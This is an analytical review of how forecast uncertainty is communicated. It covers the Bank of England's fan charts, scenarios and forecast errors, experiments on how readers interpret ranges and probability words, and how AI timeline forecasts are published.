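| 2 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.8 | −0.1 | 3.8 |

Before the pandemic, forecast errors were small and fell evenly on both sides of the central forecast. Bands drawn from those errors to contain 90 percent of outcomes would have extended about 1 point either side of it. If the later errors followed a normal distribution with the average and spread in the table, only about a fifth of outcomes would have landed inside the one-year band and about a tenth inside the two-year band. The Bank's own bands were probably wider than these because it used a longer record of errors, but they would have had to be several times wider to contain 90 percent of the later outcomes.

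Aikman and colleagues compared the Bank's fans with outcomes and found the inflation fans "relatively well calibrated" and the growth fans less so. Their own statistical model did better in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes. Fans can be well calibrated on average and still do poorly for a few years, since a 90 percent band should miss one time in ten. But the misses should be scattered, and the Bank's came in a run, mostly on the same side. Those misses are also little more than one test of the fans. For forecasts made since August 2021, the Bank had 13 one-year errors and only five three-year errors to study, and the same few shocks affected nearly all of them.

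Bands can fail because the centre is wrong, even if the width is reasonable. In 2015–19 the Bank's three-year unemployment forecasts had a typical error of 1.1 points, almost all of which came from forecasting too high, by 1.0 point on average. A forecaster who corrected for this could have drawn bands roughly half as wide.

Growth forecasts are also hard to check because statisticians revise the growth figures for years. Since August 2021, the Bank's estimates of growth in the year to the current quarter have had a typical error of 0.5 percentage points against the first published data, but 1.4 points against revised data published up to three years later. Whether growth fell inside a band can therefore depend on which data are used. Official inflation figures are not revised, so they provide a clearer test of the bands.

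Other forecasters did no better. Over the whole decade, two statistical models had one-year inflation errors 10 to 20 percent larger than the Bank's, and the average of outside forecasters was about as accurate as the Bank. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found that the Bank's inflation forecasts compared well with common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors. These comparisons are a good defence of the central projections but not much of a defence of the bands, which are meant to allow for events that nobody foresees.

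### The 8.2-point miss

In August 2021 the Bank projected that inflation would peak at 4.0 percent at the end of that year and then fall gradually towards 2 percent. Inflation instead reached 10.8 percent in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter. A symmetric 90 percent band would have needed a standard deviation of about 5 points to just include that outcome. That is eight times the typical one-year error of 2015–19, so the Bank's recent record would not have justified a band that wide.

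Bank of England staff reran the August 2021 forecast with the energy prices that actually occurred, and this removed about 4 percentage points, or half, of the miss. The Bank had assumed that gas prices would follow the futures market, which put them 77 percent below the actual price a year later. Under the Bank's usual assumptions, higher export prices in other countries account for almost 1 more point. The staff attribute a further 2 points to those export prices feeding into British inflation faster and more fully than usual.

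The interest rate assumption was also badly wrong, but this made the error in the inflation forecast smaller. Markets had expected the Bank's rate to rise by 0.45 percentage points. The committee's actual increase of 5.15 points held inflation down.

The Bank had stated its energy assumption beforehand, so that part of the miss is excusable. But the 2 extra points from export prices are a model error, because the model assumed that foreign price rises feed through slowly and incompletely. The 4-point estimate for energy comes from a model that the Bank improved after the episode, so the model it used in 2021 might have explained less of the miss, even with the right energy prices.

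Wrong assumptions, such as those about energy prices, explain even less of the Bank's forecast errors after inflation peaked. Its two-year inflation forecasts made since August 2021 have been almost 2 percentage points too low on average, even though energy prices fell faster than many of them assumed, which should have made inflation lower than forecast. The Bank mostly attributes the errors to "second-round effects", in which workers win higher pay in response to higher prices and firms then raise prices again. It also thinks that firms and workers may have permanently changed how they set prices and pay.

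### Bernanke's case against the fan chart

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting after these errors, and the Bank published his review in April (Bank of England, 2024). He recommended retiring the fan chart, arguing that it had weak conceptual foundations, told readers little that the Bank could not say more directly, and got little public attention. He wanted the Bank to publish more scenarios and give less prominence to the central forecast, which assumes that interest rates will follow the path markets expect.

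The fan chart had a conceptual problem because its centre and width described different things. The centre showed what would happen if certain conditions held, such as interest rates following the market's path, but the committee did not necessarily expect them to hold. The Bank of England accepts that its projections "may not always correspond" to what the committee thinks most likely. The committee's judgement set the skew, while the width was based on past errors, which included the effects of failed conditions, so it roughly described total uncertainty. If the committee doubted the market's path for interest rates, it already had reason to think the band was in the wrong place.

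The stated probability also looked more precise than it was. One-year inflation forecasts had a typical error of 2.4 points over 2015–25, so a 90 percent band based on that decade would extend about 4 points either side, compared with 1 point for a band based on 2015–19. Both would be labelled "90 percent", and the chart cannot show how much the band's width depends on the years chosen.

The Bank's judgement about the skew also drew suspicion. Exante Data accused the Bank of using the inflation fan to help hide the influence of mortgages on its decisions. Readers cannot tell whether the accusation is true, because the skew depends on probabilities that the committee chose in private.

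The best argument for scenarios is that they show what could cause an outcome, while a fan chart shows only how likely it is. The cause matters because the Bank of England can partly wait out 4 percent inflation if it comes from expensive oil, but has to fight it if it comes from a wage spiral. In its November 2026 report, the Bank applied the same illustrative interest-rate rule to each of its projections. Compared with the central projection, rates averaged 0.7 percentage points higher in the scenario with high energy prices and strong second-round effects, and 0.5 points lower in the scenario with weak demand.

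Scenarios had already proved useful. In August 2022 the Bank's central forecast assumed that energy prices would stay extremely high, but the committee also looked at a scenario in which they fell as futures prices implied. In November the Bank used the scenario's assumption in its central forecast. Energy prices then fell even faster, and the long recession the Bank had forecast did not happen.

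*Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (Aikman and Barwell, 2026) summarises responses from academics, market economists and business analysts, which mainly concerned the fan chart, scenarios, the central forecast and the Bank's forecasting systems. The respondents also discussed at length what Bernanke had left out, including whether the committee should publish the interest-rate path it prefers, adopt a dot plot like the Federal Reserve's, or give the staff responsibility for the forecast. All three proposals concern the path at the centre of the fan chart, and the bands would be easier to interpret if the forecasters actually expected that path.

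### What the Bank changed

Bank staff described the new approach in October 2025 in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025). They argue that larger shocks and structural change have made the environment less stable, and that no single form of analysis leads mechanically to a decision. The central projection, formerly the committee's "best collective judgement", is now a staff proposal that a majority of the committee accepts as a reasonable baseline. The Bank's November 2025 report paired it with two scenarios, one in which inflation persisted and one in which demand weakened.

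The Bank demoted the fan chart but still publishes it. Its July 2026 report has fans for inflation, growth and unemployment in the main text, around the central projection. Their width now comes only from past forecast errors, and the committee no longer uses the skew to express its view of the risks. This removes the mixture of past errors and judgement that critics objected to, but it also leaves out information. The committee judged in July that the risks to inflation were tilted upwards, and readers have to get that from the text and the scenarios because the fan does not show it.

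### April 2026: three scenarios and no forecast

The Bank dropped the fan entirely in April 2026 because it published no central projection to draw it around. In February the Bank had expected inflation to fall to 2.0 percent by the third quarter. Then the Iran war disrupted energy supplies, and the price of oil rose from about $64 a barrel to about $100. By March inflation was 3.3 percent. Reuters (2026) reported that the Bank had moved away from a single forecast because of the uncertainty the war had caused.

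The Bank of England published these three scenarios instead, all assuming that interest rates would follow the path markets expected.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | Follow futures markets | Similar peak, but stay higher for longer | Rise sharply and stay high |
| Household spending | Falls by more than usual as people save | Follows past behaviour | – |
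| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Much stronger |
| Peak inflation | A little over 3.5%, end of 2026 | A little over 3.5%, end of 2026 | Over 6%, start of 2027 |
| Inflation after three years | A little below 2% | Close to 2% | About 2.5% |

The committee voted 8–1 to leave its interest rate at 3.75 percent. The scenarios helped explain that decision by showing what would change it. Almost all of the simple policy rules the Bank tried implied higher interest rates on average than they had in February, and in Scenario C rates would have to rise well above what markets expected.

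Of the three paths, A and B had nearly the same peak in inflation and differed mainly in how far it fell afterwards, while C's peak was more than 2 points higher. The Bank gave no probabilities, but there was a hint in its note that the report's projection for the next six months was consistent with A and B and would be higher under C.

### Taylor's objections

Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, said in a June speech that the only other time in recent memory the Bank had gone without a central forecast was May 2020, at the start of the pandemic, when it published one "illustrative scenario". That scenario was still the committee's best guess, whereas none of the April paths was the best guess of either the staff or the committee.

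Taylor's main objection was that scenarios cannot provide a probability distribution. The uncertainty remains when the Bank stops drawing it; in Taylor's words, "the fan is still there." He also argued that every scenario departs from some central case, so the staff need one even if they do not publish it. If the Bank does not say what it thinks is most likely, markets and commentators will supply their own view.

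The missing probabilities matter for decisions. Suppose that failing to raise interest rates before a wage spiral harms the economy twice as much as raising them when no spiral is coming. Raising rates is then the better choice if the chance of a spiral is above one in three. Scenario C describes the spiral but doesn't indicate how likely it is. In July the Bank's staff noted that their policy simulations assume policymakers know which scenario will happen, whereas in practice the right policy depends on how likely each one is.

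Taylor credited another objection to Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee. When a publisher offers an odd number of scenarios, such as three labelled A, B and C, people tend to assume that the middle one is the central forecast, even if the publisher never intended it. Readers could assume the same about the pension actuaries' low, middle and high projections, but they would be right, because the middle one is the best estimate. An even number of scenarios would have no middle one, though readers could still average the two inner paths.

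His third objection was to how the Bank had chosen the paths. The scenarios varied energy prices and the strength of second-round effects, each with a low, medium and high setting. Of the nine possible combinations, the Bank published only the three in which both had the same setting.

| Energy prices | No second-round effects | Central judgement | Stronger effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow futures markets | **A** | T | – |
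| Stay higher for longer | – | **B** | M |
| Rise sharply and stay high | – | – | **C** |

Taylor added T, which stands for "traditional" because it uses the assumptions of the Bank's usual central forecast. M comes from a speech by Megan Greene, another committee member. Both settings change at once between A, B and C, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from energy and how much from wages and prices. Taylor roughly calculated all nine paths with help from the Bank's staff. Energy prices accounted for most of the differences in the first year, and second-round effects mattered mainly in the second and third.

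He conceded that the diagonal might be realistic, since a large energy shock may set off a wage spiral. The same question of correlation makes the pension actuaries' scenarios hard to interpret. The staff set Scenario C's energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile implied by oil and gas option prices. The whole scenario is about as unlikely as those energy prices if strong second-round effects always follow them, and less likely if they follow only sometimes. A reader who applied the 95th percentile to inflation would unknowingly be making an assumption about wages.

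Taylor did not want to go back to the old system. He praised scenarios for exploring risks and avoiding the false precision of a single path, and he accepted that the fan chart had mixed statistics with ad hoc judgement. He thought poor inputs had weakened it, especially the market path for interest rates, which has predicted actual rates very poorly for 20 years. He partly blamed that path for a run of forecasts that missed in the same direction between February 2025 and February 2026. He suggested replacing it with a model-based path like the Riksbank's, varying the number of scenarios, and giving the public some guidance on their probabilities.

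### The central projection returns

The Bank of England restored the central projection in July 2026, with a "milder" scenario and an "adverse" one on either side. Inflation peaked at 3.2 percent in the central projection, 3.0 percent in the milder scenario and 4.5 percent in the adverse one. The Bank described Scenario C from April as still possible but less likely than the adverse scenario. It also partly met Taylor's main objection, as staff chose the scenarios with the help of a new method for comparing their spread with a probability distribution. The report still gave no probability for any of the scenarios.

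In November the Bank of England projected that inflation would peak at about 5 percent in the middle of 2027, higher than the peak in the adverse scenario it had published in July, less than four months earlier. That scenario had assumed gas prices about 60 percent above the central path, but by late October gas futures were about 65 percent higher than they had been in July. The Bank says that November's central projection and two scenarios together cover a broader range than July's did.

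The July scenarios had no stated probabilities, so nobody can say whether passing the adverse one so quickly was a surprise. With a fan chart, readers could at least ask that question. The Bank's projection for the end of 2027 rose by 1.9 points between July and November. That is more than three times the typical one-year error of 2015–19 but less than the typical error of 2015–25, so a change of that size would have looked fairly ordinary on a fan chart that took the 2022 inflation into account.

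A central forecast in April would not have done much better than the scenarios either. Taylor's traditional path, T, lay between A and B, but the Bank now expects inflation to peak about midway between the peaks in B and C. A central line would have shown readers more clearly what the Bank expected, but that expectation was too low. Readers had no indication of how likely inflation was to end up in the wide gap between B and C.

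## What do readers take from each format?

Bernanke wanted the Bank of England to retire its fan chart partly because he thought readers learned little from it. *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), tested that view by comparing how well people read six kinds of chart, then tracking how people changed their own inflation forecasts after a central bank's forecast turned out wrong.

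### Six ways to draw a forecast

McMahon and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including economics PhD students, financial journalists, market participants and central bank staff. Each chart showed inflation in an invented economy over three future periods, with a short explanation beside it. The researchers paid participants extra for correct answers.

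The simplest chart was a point forecast, a single line with nothing around it. The others were:

- a fan with 70 and 90 percent bands
- a line with one 99 percent range around it
- a box plot, whose box held 50 percent of the probability and whose whiskers held 99 percent
- a dot plot of nine forecasters' most likely values
- a dial like a car's speedometer, with a probability printed for each coloured zone

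About 80 percent of the public and over 95 percent of the experts could find the most likely value, whichever chart they saw. The charts differed in how much they conveyed about uncertainty. The last two columns of the table show how many people correctly chose the probability that inflation would fall within a given range, from broad options such as "50%–74%".

| Chart | Ease of reading, 1–7 (public) | Uncertainty seen, 1–5 (public) | Correct probability (public) | Correct probability (experts) |
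|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 5.2 | 2.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Fan | 4.4 | 2.7 | 50% | 80% |
| Dot plot | 4.2 | 2.2 | under 1% | 0% |
| 99 percent range | 4.0 | 2.7 | 17% | 6% |
| Box plot | 3.9 | 2.6 | 42% | 29% |
| Dial | 3.5 | 2.5 | 42% | 65% |

The fan's 50-point lead over the point forecast needs careful interpretation, because the scoring evidently gave no credit for the right answer for the point forecast. A single line gives no probabilities, so the right answer is "cannot tell". Nearly all the experts chose it, yet they score zero in the table. A better sign of the problem with point forecasts is that more than 75 percent of the public gave a probability, although the chart contained none. With the fan, half the public still got the probability wrong, even though the shading was explained next to the chart.

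When McMahon and colleagues asked how much uncertainty the point forecast showed, half the public correctly said they couldn't tell, and the other half saw little uncertainty. This matters for figures such as Social Security's 2034 depletion date, which most people see without a range.

The public also saw no more uncertainty in the dot plot than in the single line, and some experts made the same mistake. Dots show only how far forecasters disagree, so readers of the Federal Reserve's dot plot could easily make it too.

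The experts did worse than the public with the 99 percent range, probably because many of them gave a cautious answer that McMahon and colleagues call understandable but do not count as correct. Readers can infer little from one wide range about the chance that the outcome will fall in a narrower one.

Surprisingly, the dial slightly outscored the fan among the public, 0.73 to 0.71, on a measure that gives equal weight to finding the central value and understanding the uncertainty. McMahon and colleagues still prefer the fan because both groups found the dial the hardest chart to read. That is a reasonable way to choose between two charts that work about equally well, though it reflects taste as much as comprehension.

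About 70 percent of the public understood from the point forecast that inflation was only "most likely" to move in a certain direction. The fan chart did not raise that share, and no other chart helped much.

### What happens after a miss

In their other experiment, McMahon and colleagues asked people to forecast inflation themselves. The abstract mentions 1,600 participants, but the sample was 799 people who each took part twice, which gives 1,598 observations. Each round had four steps:

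1. Participants saw 12 years of inflation and the central bank's past forecasts. They forecast inflation for the next three years and gave a range for each year.
2. They saw the bank's own forecast, either as a single line or as a fan with a 70 or 90 percent band, and could revise their answers.
3. They learned the first year's actual inflation, which missed the bank's forecast by a randomly chosen amount, and could revise again.
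4. They saw the bank's updated forecast in the same format and gave their final answers.

The researchers measured anchoring, meaning how close people's forecasts were to the bank's. For the last year, 65 percent of people's forecasts were within half a percentage point of the bank's at the start, and 90 percent were after people saw the bank's forecast. The bank's miss brought the share back down to 65 percent, and its updated forecast raised it to 84 percent, so the bank recovered most of its influence but not all.

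The effect of a miss depended on its direction. Suppose the bank forecasts inflation of 2 percent this year and 3 percent in two years. If inflation this year is 2.5 percent, the bank has missed, but inflation has moved towards the 3 percent forecast. McMahon and colleagues call this a lucky error. An outcome of 1.5 percent would be an unlucky error, because it would make the 3 percent forecast less believable.

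The next table shows how much further from the bank's forecast people were with a fan than with a single line, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Negative numbers mean people were closer with the fan.

| Stage | Both rounds | First round only |
|---|---|---|
| After the bank's forecast | +3 | +5 |
| After any miss | −1 (not significant) | +2 (not significant) |
| After an unlucky miss | −5 | 0 (not significant) |
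| After a large unlucky miss | −12 | −6 (not significant) |
| After a large unlucky miss with inflation too high | −25 | −15 |
| After the updated forecast | +1 (not significant) | +4 (weakly significant) |

McMahon and colleagues describe the fan as an insurance policy. It slightly reduces the bank's influence at first but preserves more than that after a bad miss, perhaps because people who have seen a band expect some error. Some evidence supports this, but it is narrower than the summary suggests. The fan made no significant difference when averaged over all misses, or once people had seen the updated forecast, whatever kind of miss came before.

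The 25-point benefit comes from comparing each person's two rounds. When the researchers compared different people instead, the benefit was about 15 points, whether they used both rounds or only the first. Their conclusion says the benefit is around five times the loss, at 26 points against 5, but those figures come from different estimates. The ratio is about eight on the main estimates and three on the first round alone. On the main estimates, a fan would do more good than harm if the worst kind of miss happened more than about 12 percent of the time (3 / 25). On the first round alone, that kind of miss would have to happen more than a third of the time.

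The setting also favored the fan chart. The inflation figures came from an economic model, and the bank's forecasts were the best possible for that model, so a 90 percent band contained 90 percent of simulated outcomes. Participants also saw only one miss per round, whereas the Bank of England had a run of them after 2021. A real bank's band may be too narrow, in which case it could offer much less protection or even make things worse.

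### Fans and people's own ranges

The experiment gives stronger support for another benefit of fans. McMahon and colleagues asked participants to choose bounds that would "almost certainly include the true value". Between 65 and 75 percent of the ranges were narrower than the interquartile range of past inflation, which covers the middle half of the values, so they would often have missed the true value.

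Readers who saw a fan chart gave wider ranges on average, and the effect persisted after the forecast missed and was updated. Nearly all of the initial effect came from the 90 percent fan, which widened ranges by about 10 percent of the interquartile range. The 70 percent fan had no significant effect at first. The width of the fan made no clear difference to anchoring. A publisher who wants readers to grasp how uncertain a forecast is should therefore probably show a wide band.

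Even so, readers remained far too confident. People who saw a single line gave ranges averaging roughly 1 percentage point, and the wide fan added about 0.12 points. The interquartile range of past inflation was 1.25 points, so if inflation followed a normal distribution, a 90 percent band would be about 3 points wide.

Participants may have chosen narrow ranges partly as a sensible gamble, since the researchers paid more for a narrower range if it contained the outcome. But the payment rule was the same for everyone, so it can't explain why the wide fan made a difference.

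### Does a band weaken the central figure?

Earlier laboratory work favoured point forecasts. In *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, Rholes and Petersen (2020) had groups of seven people forecast inflation over 30 periods in an artificial economy, where each group's median forecasts helped determine inflation. Some groups saw no central bank projection, some saw a line, and some saw a line with a band one standard deviation either side.

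Their explanation of why a band might matter is simple. A person's forecast is a weighted average of their own guess and the bank's projection:

forecast = *α* × own guess + (1 − *α*) × bank's projection

If the bank admits to more uncertainty, people may give more weight, *α*, to their own guess and less to the bank's projection. Suppose someone's guess is 4 percent and the bank projects 2 percent. The person forecasts 2.5 percent if *α* is 0.25 and 3 percent if it is 0.5.

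When the bank published its projection as a line alone, 41 percent of forecasts for the next period were within 5 basis points of the bank's projection, compared with 34 percent when it added a band and 15 percent when it published nothing. For forecasts two periods ahead, adding the band reduced the share from 31 to 23 percent. People who saw the band also reported more uncertainty about their own forecasts and made slightly larger errors. In the group economies, however, neither kind of projection made inflation significantly more stable.

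Part of the line's advantage came from coordination, since people gained by following the projection if the others in their group followed it too. When Rholes and Petersen gave each person a separate economy, fewer people used the projection, and showing a band reduced its use further, from 38 to 25 percent. The year a trust fund runs out does not depend on the public's forecasts in this way, so adding a band to a depletion date can do less harm.

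A survey of 5,000 Canadian households gave more mixed results. Kostyshyna and Petersen (2023), in *The Effects of Communicating Inflation Uncertainty on Household Expectations*, conducted it in spring 2020, when people expected inflation of 7 to 8 percent and the actual rate was 1.9 percent. They gave some households the Bank of Canada's one-year outlook as a single figure and others the same figure with a 95 percent interval. The interval made the outlook more effective immediately, but the single figure had the longer-lasting effect. McMahon and colleagues cite the study as evidence that point forecasts anchor better at first, which is the opposite of the result for the Bank of Canada's outlook.

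Adding a range around professional forecasters' average weakened anchoring on that average by 6 percentage points. Kostyshyna and Petersen suspect this was because the range contained a round number, 2 percent, and people picked that instead. A publisher who adds a range may therefore give readers new figures to anchor on.

The effect of ranges also depended on education. Six months later, the least educated people who had seen ranges expected inflation to be about 1 point higher than similar people who had seen precise figures. Among more educated people, ranges lowered expected inflation by about 1.2 points. Neither group was shown further information in the meantime, so the difference was in what they retained.

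Whether weaker anchoring is a drawback depends on the publisher's purpose. A central bank wants people to expect inflation close to its forecast because their expectations affect wages and prices. Rholes and Petersen therefore count it as a disadvantage that the band made people less sure, while McMahon and colleagues count a similar effect of the fan chart as a benefit. When legislators are deciding how early to act on a depletion date, the main reason to publish a range is to get them to put less weight on the central year.

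### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Publishers often worry that a range will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. In one, 1,122 people read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others also read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

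On a seven-point scale, trust in the figure averaged 4.5 when it appeared alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal statement. The difference between the first two averages was not statistically significant. Trust in the people who wrote the report was the same with the range as without it, but slightly lower with the verbal statement.

When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, a numerical range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and had no clear effect on trust in the source. A verbal statement of uncertainty reduced trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. In an experiment about migration, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less overall, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty much as everyone else did.

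Small differences in wording changed how readers responded. In a mock news article, saying unemployment fell "by 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not significantly reduce trust in the number. Trust did fall significantly when the article left out the central figure or wrote the same range as "±99,000". Calling the figure "estimated" did not reduce trust, but readers saw no more uncertainty than when the figure appeared alone.

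These figures all describe the present or the past, while a projection is about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, compared the two in May 2020. They told 2,309 people in Britain either how many people had died of COVID-19 per day in the past week or how many were forecast to die per day in the next. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, and some readers also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. Giving a range did not reduce trust in either kind of figure or its source. A verbal statement of uncertainty reduced trust in the number but not in the people who produced it.

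Kerr and colleagues also tested a current hospitalisation rate on 10,519 people in 12 countries. The sample was large enough to detect that showing a range slightly lowered trust in the number, by 0.15 points out of seven, but they found no significant loss of trust in the source. By contrast, in another study they describe, people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths reported less trust in scientists generally than people who saw a single number.

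Numerical ranges may preserve trust partly because many readers barely register them. In Kerr and colleagues' British study, people who saw the range of 371 to 1,081 rated the forecast no more uncertain than people who saw 591 alone. In one of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, halving or doubling the width of a range did not significantly change how uncertain the figure seemed. Readers who do not know how wide such ranges usually are cannot tell when one is wide, so publishers probably need to tell them.

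None of the trust studies showed readers what happened afterwards. Trust in a range might rise when the outcome lands inside it and fall when it doesn't. McMahon and colleagues come closest to testing this, but they measured whether people's forecasts stayed near the bank's, which is only an indirect sign of trust.

### "Likely" or 70 percent?

Many official forecasts use probability words, as the Social Security Trustees do when they call costs outside their scenarios' range unlikely. On average, people take "likely" to mean about 70 percent, but individuals differ a good deal. These differences do not seem to come mainly from nationality. In Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, a post about a large public quiz, Americans' estimates for the same phrase were only about 1.03 times as high as British people's.

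Some organisations publish a table that gives each probability word a numerical range, so that "likely" might mean 60 to 85 percent. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that readers often ignore such tables. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested putting the number in the sentence itself. Their 1,202 participants agreed more closely with the official scheme, and were better at telling low probabilities from high ones, when they saw numbers, or words with numbers, than when they saw words alone.

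Probability words can also carry advice. "There is a small chance the fund will run out by 2032" and "the fund is unlikely to run out by 2032" could both describe a 10 percent probability, but the first sounds like a warning and the second like reassurance. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* argues that people hear a recommendation in such wording even when the expert gives none, and that this affects how credible the expert seems once the outcome is known. It recommends that experts use numbers for forecasts and give advice separately, with reasons.

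Forecasters who have a number do better to state it, because a vague word leaves each reader to choose a different number. If the number is a rough judgement, "70 percent" may look more exact than it is. Forecasters can address this by giving a range or explaining where the number came from.

### Scenarios, dates and officials

The experiments provide much less evidence about scenarios. McMahon and colleagues wrote questions about charts that combine a baseline with a scenario, including one on whether readers think the scenario's outcome would "definitely occur" if its triggering event happened, but they report no answers. Their results cover 1,132 of the 1,875 chart readings they collected, and the scenario charts presumably account for the rest.

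In the closest test, a small one reported in *Approaches to Displaying Information to Assist Decisions under Uncertainty*, Kreye, Goh and colleagues showed 44 cost engineers at a defence conference a forecast of a raw material's price. All of them saw the same minimum, medium and maximum values, 13 as three trend lines, 15 as a bar chart and 16 as a fan chart. The engineers could answer with a single figure or a range, and many gave a single figure. The fan chart led 75 percent of its readers to consider the uncertainty, and Kreye and colleagues judged it the best of the three displays.

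That is some evidence, though not strong, against drawing low, middle and high projections as three bare lines. Seventy-five percent of 16 is only 12 people, so two or three different answers would have changed the result noticeably. The experiment also measured only whether the engineers considered uncertainty, not whether they judged it correctly.

Readers may also give the middle projection too much weight. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes*, Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen found that people shown a whole distribution of results tended to predict the middle ones and overestimated how likely those were. This supports Goodhart's worry that readers treat the middle of three scenarios as the forecast, and suggests they will then be too confident in it.

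Forecasters sometimes say that their outer scenarios are meant to be plausible rather than probable. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants chose extreme values that were "still probable" and others chose ones that were "still plausible". The two groups chose similar values. Calling a scenario "plausible" may therefore do little to make forecasters consider more surprising futures.

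None of these experiments gave readers the same scenarios with and without probabilities, so they don't show whether Taylor's complaint about the Bank of England's three unweighted paths is justified. Given the results on numbers and words, it is reasonable to expect that stated probabilities would help, but readers might also ignore every scenario except the most likely one.

The experiments used values at fixed dates, such as inflation next year, and none showed readers a distribution for the date of an event. Some findings should carry over to AI timelines, because readers tend to see a figure given alone as fairly certain, whatever it measures. The fan chart's advantage is harder to transfer, because a distribution of dates spreads along the time axis and an ordinary fan chart has no place to show the chance that the event never happens.

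Few of the participants resembled the officials who would use such forecasts. McMahon and colleagues' experts included some central bank staff, but the researchers recruited them through personal contacts and did not report their answers separately. The experts and the public ranked the charts in a similar order, so a format that works for the public would probably suit officials too. But one in five of the experts still misread the probability from a fan chart, and none of them had to give a minister a single number.

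## How are AI timelines published, and how have the dates moved?

The newest central dates for advanced AI run from 2027 to 2116, depending on whether the source is a survey of researchers, a forecasting website, an expert panel, a research group's model or the head of an AI company. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because they are forecasting different events.

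### Who gives the dates

The largest surveys of AI timelines go to researchers who have presented work at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues asked them in 2022 and again in 2023 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer moved from 2060 to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. The expected wait fell from 38 years to 24 in one year. The 2023 survey was still the newest of its size when RAND reviewed the field in April 2026, so the latest estimate from a survey that large reflects what researchers expected in 2023.

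The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer panel, LEAP, of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether such forecasts can be graded, reports that the median date for AGI in LEAP's April and May 2026 survey was 2050. LEAP defines AGI as a system that beats a top-10-percent expert at 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost.

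The forecasting website Metaculus publishes a single pooled distribution for when AI will meet a detailed list of criteria. Over about five years, the expected wait fell from about 50 years to about five, which put the date near 2030. Some of the Metaculus criteria involve robotics, while LEAP's definition excludes physical work, yet LEAP's date is 20 years later. The definitions can't explain that gap, so the two groups must really disagree, perhaps because people who choose to forecast AI on a website already expect it soon.

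The AI Futures Project, a small research group, builds a model of AI progress, and each author then adjusts the result by judgement, rather as the Bank of England's committee did with its fan. For most of 2026 the group's main milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for it in August:

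| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early ends of the ranges are within five months of each other, while the late ends are 40 years apart. The medians alone don't show that the authors agreed about how soon the Automated Coder could arrive but disagreed about how long it might take if progress stalled.

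In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) considered a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A company reaches this milestone when it would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They all now think a company will probably reach it in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said "possibly" by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly" by 2030. The second statement is more useful because it adds a late limit, which makes clear that AI of this kind could come after 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction at all, but criticizes the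 prediction as imprecise and judges it unlikely to come true. Sarma and colleagues say that, as of early 2026, some laboratory leaders expected AGI within one to four years.

| Source | Event | Form | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Pooled distribution | Median 2047 |
| Same survey | Machines can do every job | Pooled distribution | Median 2116 |
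| LEAP panel, mid-2026 | AI beats top experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks | Median of a panel | 2050 |
| Metaculus, 2025 | AI meets a list of test criteria | Pooled distribution | About 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can replace a company's whole research staff | A distribution for each author | Probably in 2027 |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | A period | Early 2027 |
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | A single year | 2027 |

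### How the question moves the answer

A survey can name a probability and ask for the year, or name a year and ask for the probability. Someone who says there is a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2045 should also answer "50 percent" when asked for the probability of AGI by 2045. In practice, people asked for the probability tend to give answers that imply a later date. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years when the definition stays the same.

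That is about as large as the 13-year change between Grace's two surveys. Both surveys used both kinds of question, so the wording doesn't explain the change. But surveys by different teams could easily differ by a decade because of wording alone. Converting one form into the other is also risky. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's 2018 median as 2070, but he actually gave a 30 percent chance by 2040, and the group guessed the rest.

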